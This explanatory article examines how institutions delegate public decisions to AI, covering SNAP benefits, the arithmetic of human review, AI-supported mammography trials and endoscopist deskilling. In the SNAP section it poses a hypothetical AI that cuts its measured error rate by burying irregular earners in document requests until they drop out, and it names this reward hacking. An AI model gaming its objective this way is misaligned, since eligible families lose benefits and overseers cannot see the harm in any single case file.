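# Delegating high-stakes public decisions to AI: too much, too little, or the wrong tasks

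## What it means to hand an institution's work to an AI system

Delegation to AI means having an AI system do part of an institution's work that a person would otherwise do. Governments and companies have run payrolls and pension payments on fixed-rule software for decades. Machine learning, especially large language models (LLMs, systems trained on vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose), has extended automation to tasks for which staff use judgement, such as reading a scan, estimating a defendant's risk or drafting a regulation. Hospitals, insurers, courts, ministries, armies and AI companies themselves now delegate such tasks, and people can lose their income, liberty or life as a result of the decisions that follow.

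An institution can delegate too much, relying on an AI system more than its reliability justifies. It can delegate too little, leaving people to do work that AI would do better. Or it can delegate the wrong tasks, giving AI work it is unsuited to. These errors are hard to tell apart if one thinks of a decision as a single act. Most institutional decisions are part of a workflow that runs from gathering facts through analysing, recommending, deciding and acting to correcting mistakes on appeal. An institution can delegate any one of these steps and keep the rest.

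### One claim for food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) is the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. It served about 41.7 million people a month in fiscal year 2024, according to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026). The federal government sets the rules and the states run the offices. A household applies and sends in evidence of its income and costs. A caseworker interviews someone from the household, checks the documents, and works out whether the household qualifies and for how much. The state then notifies the household of the decision and pays the benefits if it approved them. A household that disagrees can contest the decision. Recipients must recertify every 6 to 12 months, with another interview.

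Engineers have a standard vocabulary for the parts of such a chain. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four classes of function that a designer can automate: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each class can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. States already automate some SNAP functions more than others. The examples below come from *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees the programme.

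| Stage | In a SNAP claim | What one state has automated |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting documents and answers | Kentucky: software scans verification documents and uploads them; a worker assigns them to a case |
| Information analysis | Comparing the documents with the record | Georgia: a bot fills in some recertification forms and flags mismatches; a worker reviews the case and recertifies |
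| Decision and action selection | Settling eligibility and amount | Illinois: a bot processes periodic reports in which nothing has changed; a worker handles the others |
| Action implementation | Paying, stopping payment, sending notice | Texas: a bot sends an adverse notice to one-person households whom official records list as dead |

Georgia's arrangement is the clearest example of dividing the work by stage, since the bot may "prepare, but not certify". Illinois divides it by case, with the machine finishing the easy reports and passing the rest along. Texas has automated several consecutive stages, up to and including the notice, but only for a narrow class of household and only when the records match perfectly. So how much an agency has delegated depends on at least two things, which steps it hands over and for which cases.

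Most of these tools are bots that follow fixed rules with no discretion. They are not AI under the memo's definition, and a state need only notify the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) of them. The memo defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A state needs prior approval for AI systems, and must explain, among other things, how it would audit an individual action by the system if someone appealed. Federal law also reserves interviews and decisions on eligibility and benefit levels for state civil servants recruited on merit, according to the FNS policy background for states. FNS also has guidance on waivers from this rule.

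The four stages end with action, but a benefit claim can continue to an appeal. In California, a county must send a notice that gives the legal basis for approving, refusing, cutting or ending benefits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reports that this notice is often the only visible account of how the county applied the rules. A claimant who appeals has to argue against the reason given in the notice. An agency that automates the notice therefore also affects the appeal, even if a human judge still hears it.

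Even a single stage of an institution's work can be divided into smaller tasks. In unemployment insurance, when a worker and a former employer disagree about why the job ended, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions to both. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with Colorado's labour department to delegate only the drafting of those questions. Eight adjudicators drafted questionnaires for historical claims, using the AI tool in some weeks and not in others, and quality-assurance staff compared the results blind. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The quality reviewers showed no clear preference for the assisted drafts.

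The same reviewers did tend to prefer the model's unedited questions to those the department had sent at the time. In only 90 comparisons, they preferred the model's questions 54% of the time and the department's 31%, with the rest ties. Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the adjudicators in the trial were unusually good or took extra care because it was a trial. A tool that adds nothing for an expert with time to spare might still help a new recruit facing a backlog. Whether an agency concludes that it has delegated too little can therefore depend on which comparison it picks.

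The stakes also depend on which step is handed to AI. In 2013 Michigan began using a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. According to Magesh and colleagues, this led to more than 20,000 false accusations, and some people were fined as much as $100,000. By contrast, a badly drafted question wastes some of a claimant's time, and the adjudicator can delete it before the claimant sees it.

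An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions rather than only returning answers, so it can go through several stages before a person reviews the work. This is one reason *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as more than dividing up a job. In the paper's account, the delegator also hands over authority and responsibility, and somebody has to remain accountable for the outcome.

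### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The errors of delegation have older relatives in research on pilots and other operators of automated machinery. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, gave four terms:

- *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is overreliance on it, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
- *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it.
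- *Abuse* is the work of designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for what this does to human performance.

Misuse corresponds to delegating too much, and disuse to delegating too little. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe misuse as relying too heavily on an automated aid and disuse as under-using it. The correspondence is imperfect because misuse and disuse are errors by an operator using a machine, while delegating too much or too little is an error by an institution, which may have removed the operator altogether.

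Much misuse takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to overlook problems it fails to flag. Disuse often results from false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who forget the base rate, which is how often the problem they want to detect actually occurs. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It will raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Staff who find that only about 15% of the alarms are real will soon stop checking any of them, including the 90 real ones.

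Of Parasuraman and Riley's terms, "abuse" comes closest to delegating the wrong tasks, but the match is looser. They worried that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, so that the human job becomes a by-product. In an office, software might process all the routine claims while the caseworker spends the day watching it. This could cause deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it. There is some evidence of deskilling in colonoscopy.

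A task can also be wrong for AI because of its own features. Tomašev and colleagues list several, of which four matter most for public decisions: how severe the consequences of failure are, how easy the result is to verify, whether it can be undone, and how much success depends on preference rather than fact. Copying wages from a pay stub suits AI on the last three, since anyone can compare the number with the stub and easily correct it before the money goes out. Deciding whether a worker's complaint about unsafe staffing was reason enough to quit is a poor fit on at least two, since no document contains the answer and reasonable adjudicators differ. An agency could not tell from high average accuracy across all claims which of these two tasks it had handed over.

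### A mistake and a misaligned goal

When an AI system does harm, it may have made a mistake while pursuing the goal its users intended, or it may have competently pursued a different, misaligned goal. A single hypothetical case can include both problems.

Suppose a state trains an AI system to lower its SNAP payment error rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that this rate is the total of dollars overpaid and underpaid as a percentage of benefits issued, and that the federal government estimates it from a sample of households that receive benefits. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of its benefit bill, which for some states could mean over a billion dollars a year. If the system enters wages of $2,100 as $1,200, it has made a mistake. Now suppose instead that households with irregular earnings produce most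 of the payment errors, and that training has led the system to send them repeated requests for documents until many give up. The error rate falls because households that no longer receive benefits are not in the sample. The system has improved the number it was trained on, but the state wanted eligible families to get the right amount.

Tomašev and colleagues use "reward misspecification" for designers giving a system an imperfect or incomplete objective, and "reward hacking" for the system exploiting loopholes in that objective to score well. Neither requires a machine with a secret plan, and both can happen without a machine at all. For example, Chohlas-Wood notes that some states facing a new charge have considered restricting eligibility for SNAP or leaving the program.

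The two failures need different remedies. A reviewer who has the pay stub can catch the wrong wage. Checking individual outputs more carefully would do little about the request for one more document, because the request looks reasonable in each file and the harm shows only when someone counts the people who dropped out.

### When human review helps

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each AI output before it takes effect. Whether this reduces the number of errors can be calculated.

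Let the AI system get a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer overturns a share *d* of its wrong answers and, being fallible, a share *f* of its right ones. Take the answers to be yes or no, so that overturning a wrong answer puts it right. The errors that remain are the wrong answers the reviewer let through plus the right answers the reviewer spoiled:

errors after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

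Without review the error share would be *e*. Review removes *ed* and adds *f*(1 − *e*), so it helps only if

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If a system errs in 4% of cases, the right-hand side is 0.96 / 0.04, or 24, so the reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as to overturn a right one.

Suppose the AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 400 wrong. A hasty reviewer with *d* = 30% and *f* = 2% corrects 120 of those errors but also overturns 192 of the 9,600 right answers, so the error rate rises from 4% to 4.72%. A careful reviewer with *d* = 70% and *f* = 0.5% corrects 280 errors and overturns 48 right answers, so the rate falls to 1.68%. Even an *f* of 2% can outweigh the corrections because it applies to 24 times as many cases as *d* does.

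The hasty reviewer changed 312 answers and the careful one 328, so their override rates, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes, are 3.12% and 3.28%. An agency that tracked only this rate would think the two performed about equally well. To tell them apart, it needs outcome feedback, which is later evidence of whether each decision was right, such as a thorough audit of a random sample of cases. Appeals are a poor substitute. Daw and colleagues take up the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

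The threshold rises as the AI improves. It is 9 at an error rate of 10%, 24 at 4% and 99 at 1%. The hasty reviewer, whose ratio is 15, would have brought the 10% system's error rate down to 8.8%, but the same reviewer adds errors when the system's error rate is 4%. In practice, *d* may well fall as the AI improves, because a reviewer who rarely meets an error has less reason to look for one.

Few measured values of *d* and *f* exist, but Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) come close to providing them in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a multiple-choice test on California's SNAP rules. For 94 of them, each question came with a chatbot's suggestion, which the researchers had fixed in advance as right or wrong. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, caseworkers without a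 chatbot got 38% right. Caseworkers with a chatbot got 72.9% right when its suggestion was correct and 18.5% when it was incorrect.

If we treat the experiment as a review of the chatbot, *d* is about 0.185 and *f* is about 0.27, so the caseworkers were more likely to reject a right suggestion than to repair a wrong one. At those rates, their review would improve on the chatbot's own answers only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 59% of the time. This is a harsh reading of the caseworkers, because the test was deliberately hard, they had agreed not to look anything up, and their job is to advise applicants, not decide claims. An eligibility worker with the file and the policy manual open would probably do better, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

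The study does show misuse and disuse in the same group of people. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate scored 76.3% on average, well above the 49% of those with no chatbot but well below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Caseworkers' perceptions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Whether keeping a person in the loop worked therefore depends on whether the result is compared with the person alone or the machine alone. The inequality above covers only the comparison with the machine alone.

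An agency can also lower the threshold by changing what the reviewer sees. In the design that Chohlas-Wood simulates, a caseworker makes the preliminary decision, an LLM compares it with the documents and flags specific discrepancies, and an experienced reviewer checks the flags before any money goes out. The agency delegates part of the checking to the LLM, but people still make the decisions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of flags point to a real error, so *e* is 80% among the flagged items and the threshold falls from 24 to 0.25.

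In the simulation, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. This result depends on assumed rates of detection and correction, and Chohlas-Wood calls the technology's effectiveness at this task largely unproven. The design also has reviewers dismiss false flags, which amounts to setting *f* at zero. Flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned and that left no trace in the file.

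All of this counts errors equally. In fiscal year 2024, auditors ignored discrepancies of up to $56 when calculating the official rate, but above that threshold the formula counts a wrongly refused family and a modest overpayment as one error each. Weighting errors by harm can reverse the conclusion, though someone has to choose the weights by judgment rather than calculation. The hasty reviewer corrected 120 answers and spoiled 192, so that reviewer was worth having if each error corrected would have done more than 1.6 times as much harm as each error introduced.

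The formula also omits what the state owes the person regardless of the error rate. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American courts have treated welfare benefits as a property interest, so a state that takes them away owes the recipient notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. Approval by a reviewer the recipient never meets does not provide that chance to be heard. It may not amount to meaningful human control either. There are several competing theories and legal tests of such control, but it roughly means that people understand a decision, can change it and can answer for it, rather than just formally approving it.

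Some claimants never get a decision on the merits. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal court found that Missouri's SNAP call centre was so congested that the state violated applicants' right to due process. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Daw and colleagues report that in one month of 2023, half of all applicants were refused for not completing an interview. No AI judged those claims, and a reviewer checking the eligibility calculations would have found nothing to correct.

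## Breast cancer screening: AI takes over part of the reading

Breast screening programmes take X-ray images, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two people read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging. In the German version, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists read the images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. In Britain, the step equivalent to this discussion is called arbitration.

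Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so the readers spend most of their time on healthy breasts. They still miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in Germany detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Cancers found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening are called interval cancers. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme and saw signs of cancer in 37.

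### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public programme to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to recall.

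*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that using AI for part of the reading cut the workload by 44%. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so only about 12 women in 100 would have had a second reader.

| Outcome in MASAI | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
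| False positives (interim analysis) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The false-positive figures cover the first 80,033 women and come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The last three rows are from the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

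The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, the primary outcome. But MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end is below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

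The margin reflects a judgement about how much added risk is acceptable in exchange for less work and more cancers found at screening. The result applies only to the workflow as a whole. No group in MASAI had its mammograms read by AI alone, so we can't tell from the trial whether the radiologists improved on the software. We also can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the marks on the images.

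### PRAIM and the trouble with letting radiologists choose

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger, covering 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites in routine screening. The software, made by Vara, which employs some of the co-authors, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist read these without help, and the software showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

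Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The women were not randomised, so these figures are model estimates rather than simple counts. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI-supported software for examinations tagged normal, then went back to their old software for the harder ones, partly because it had better zoom. As a result, the comparison group had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms.

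Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that the two groups matched on the AI's prediction and on which radiologists had read them. The raw counts were 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 with AI support, against 6.0 and 38.4 without it. After weighting, the gain in detection more than doubled and the excess of recalls disappeared. The weighting may well be right. A check with a placebo in place of the AI showed a difference of only 0.8%, though with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. But weighting can balance only the factors researchers think to include, whereas randomisation tends to balance the others too.

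The rise in detection is also less typical than MASAI and PRAIM suggest. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found almost the same detection rate with AI as with conventional double reading (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Among the triage studies, MASAI was the only clear outlier. The evidence that AI can reduce the number of readings without lowering detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises detection.

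### National programmes

New Zealand plans to have AI do one of the two readings now required for each mammogram. Its health service is choosing a system and plans to begin the rollout in early 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *AI breast screening tool one step closer* (2026). Britain is first running another trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), whose first invitations went out in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

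EDITH should answer some questions that MASAI left open. The trial aims to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The researchers will randomise whole clinic days to standard double reading, AI as the second reader, or AI triage similar to MASAI's. They will consider at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Enrolment runs until November 2028 and counting interval cancers requires three more years of follow-up, so the final results will come in late 2031 at the earliest.

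### Why adding a person does not always help

Both governments promise that clinicians will keep control of the decisions. But experiments suggest that people often can't tell good AI advice from bad, so a clinician with AI advice may not do better than either would alone.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from past cases. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The study measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. On average, seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

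The radiologists shifted their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by too little, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading when both came from the same image. Suppose that disease and health start out equally likely, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at three to one. The AI also gives odds of three to one, based on the same shadow. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would make the odds nine to one, but both estimates here rest on the same evidence, so the odds should stay close to three to one.

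AI help improved radiologists' diagnoses when its predictions were highly confident and made them worse when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The classifier they used dates from 2019, so a current system might do better by itself, but that would not stop radiologists from double counting.

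The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight, but readers can also give it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers invented a suggested rating for each mammogram, presented it as coming from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because the suggestions were invented, the results show how readers respond to AI errors but not how often such errors would occur in practice.

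Later work supports the finding for inexperienced readers and is less clear for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts. In a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees changed their confidence but not their rating, most often because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

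Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Where the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Where the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than the people alone (*g* = 0.46).

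Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%, lower than the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and many of the tasks were very different from clinical work, but the pattern fits Agarwal's radiologists, most of whom were less accurate than the AI they consulted.

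In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. MASAI is closer to those three, because the AI's score determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram before any of them looked at it. Still, MASAI's advantage is only over radiologists working without AI, and AI help usually looks good in that kind of comparison.

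PRAIM gives some idea of what radiologists add to AI in screening. Radiologists with AI support recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or about one per 95 recalls, compared with about one per seven among all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under standard reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies 1,905 recalls depends on values as much as accuracy. The radiologists also rejected about half of the safety-net alerts they saw, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

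Human review did more good when the AI raised many false alarms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 45,602 British women to compare two human readers with one human reader and Google's AI. Pairs of readers arbitrated the disputed cases afresh. Judging by the published rates, arbitration between the human reader and the AI spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but it also decided against recalling about 117 women who had cancer or whose cancer appeared within about three years. Few of the flagged women had cancer, which is when a human check is worthwhile under the review formula for benefit claims.

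The arbitrators dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly recalled, and 80 of those cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next round. The arbitrators were not solely at fault, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to overrule it.

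### What made the task suitable, and what delay costs

In breast cancer screening, readers make the same narrow decision about every woman, whether to recall her, using much the same set of images each time. Further tests settle most suspicions within weeks, while cancer registries and the next screening round reveal many of the missed cancers. Researchers could therefore compare workflows on tens of thousands of women, using measures that screening programmes already trusted. Because two people were already reading each mammogram, a programme could drop one reader and still have a person look at every image.

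Where AI has passed such tests, delegating too little also does harm. The British programme carries out about 2.1 million screenings a year, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025). If AI support found one more cancer per 1,000 women, as PRAIM estimated, each year without it would mean about 2,100 cancers found later. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April 2025 as the start of EDITH's testing, but the first invitations went out 19 months after that. If EDITH leads to national adoption and its late start delays adoption by the same 19 months, that delay alone would mean about 3,300 cancers found later.

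These numbers depend heavily on which study one uses. With the meta-analysis's ratio of 1.01, the yearly figure would drop below 200, and the main loss from waiting would be radiologists' time. Second readings of healthy breasts leave radiologists less time for biopsies, and O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, puts the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 29%, with 39% forecast for 2029.

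Institutions can easily overlook the harm of waiting to adopt AI. A patient may find out and complain if an AI system misses her tumour, but if two human readers miss it, she will probably never learn that software would have caught it. Trials are still worthwhile because they produce evidence during the wait. EDITH's design reduces the conflict between gathering that evidence and avoiding delay, because about two-thirds of participants will get AI-supported reading while researchers are still measuring its effects.

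### Overdiagnosis, new scanners and other populations

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms and treating them can only harm the women who have them. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. In PRAIM, AI support was associated with a 68% increase in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small and could be due to chance.

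MASAI's results look better on this point. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening (interval cancers). The remaining 1.2 would have been found at a later screening or perhaps never. Higher sensitivity can't show which, because detecting a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity. With the same extra detections but no reduction in interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Later screening rounds offer a better test. If the AI group then has fewer cancers than the other group, the programme was finding them early; otherwise, many of the extra cancers were probably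 overdiagnosed.

The AI's performance can also change when equipment or patients change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's system at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold for recall using images from 2016. In 2023 it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. In the 2016 images, it would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

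The system could still rank cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before, so the problem was mostly the threshold. Kelly and colleagues raised it after about two weeks, which brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10%. A threshold set too high would be harder to notice, because missed cancers can take years to appear, while excess recalls show up within days. Software updates can also change the scores. In Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave 93.5% of screen-detected cancers the top score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. A rule that sends every mammogram scored 10 to a second reader can therefore select different women after an update.

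MASAI tested one system in one country, on women whose median age was about 54. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, shows how far results can vary elsewhere. It measures accuracy as the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case. The average was 0.89, and the range expected in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. Kelly and colleagues found no worrying differences by ethnicity or deprivation in their British data, though some groups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion. Google's system could not process 8.7% of the cases in the arbitration study, for reasons such as breast implants, so a programme that adopts it still needs enough people to read those mammograms twice. Those people will have had less practice, a risk researchers have measured more directly in colonoscopy.

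## Colonoscopy: what happens to doctors' skill when AI does the spotting

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and, while withdrawing it, looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist still steers the camera, decides what is in the box and removes any polyps, so the hospital delegates only part of the search to the software.

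### The adenoma detection rate

The usual measure of doctors' skill at spotting polyps is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) examined 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 specialists. Each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer and a 5% lower risk of fatal bowel cancer, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening, Diagnosis and Treatment. A New Era*. The benefit may level off at higher rates. In Polish data reported by Healio (2025), patients had a lower cancer risk when their doctor's rate improved from below 26%, but not when it had started higher.

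AI generally raises the detection rate in trials. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI increased detection by 20% and cut missed adenomas by 55%. Most of the extra growths found were tiny, and AI did not significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. A high detection rate may predict fewer cancers mainly because it reflects a doctor's careful inspection of the whole bowel. AI could raise the rate by finding more tiny adenomas without making the inspection any more careful.

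No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports an analysis of US health records in which the rate of cancers found between colonoscopies in the AI era (2022–2025) was nearly half that in 2015–2019. But other things besides AI also changed between those periods.

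### Nineteen Polish doctors

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The main comparison was between colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and those done without AI in the three months after. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

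The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the AI was installed, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

If the relationship that Corley and colleagues found applied here, a six-point fall would mean about 20% more bowel cancers after colonoscopy. That is probably too pessimistic, because they compared different doctors doing screening colonoscopies, while the Polish study compared the same doctors at two times. The Polish doctors also found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods.

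On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. A trial covering only the months after installation would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from AI. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own rate before installation, though chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of AI's apparent benefit in randomised trials may arise because exposure to AI had already made doctors worse at the unassisted colonoscopies in the control groups.

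### Did AI cause the fall?

The lower rate on AI days also fits a simpler explanation, that something else reduced detection in every colonoscopy. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time.

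The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and included more men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason.

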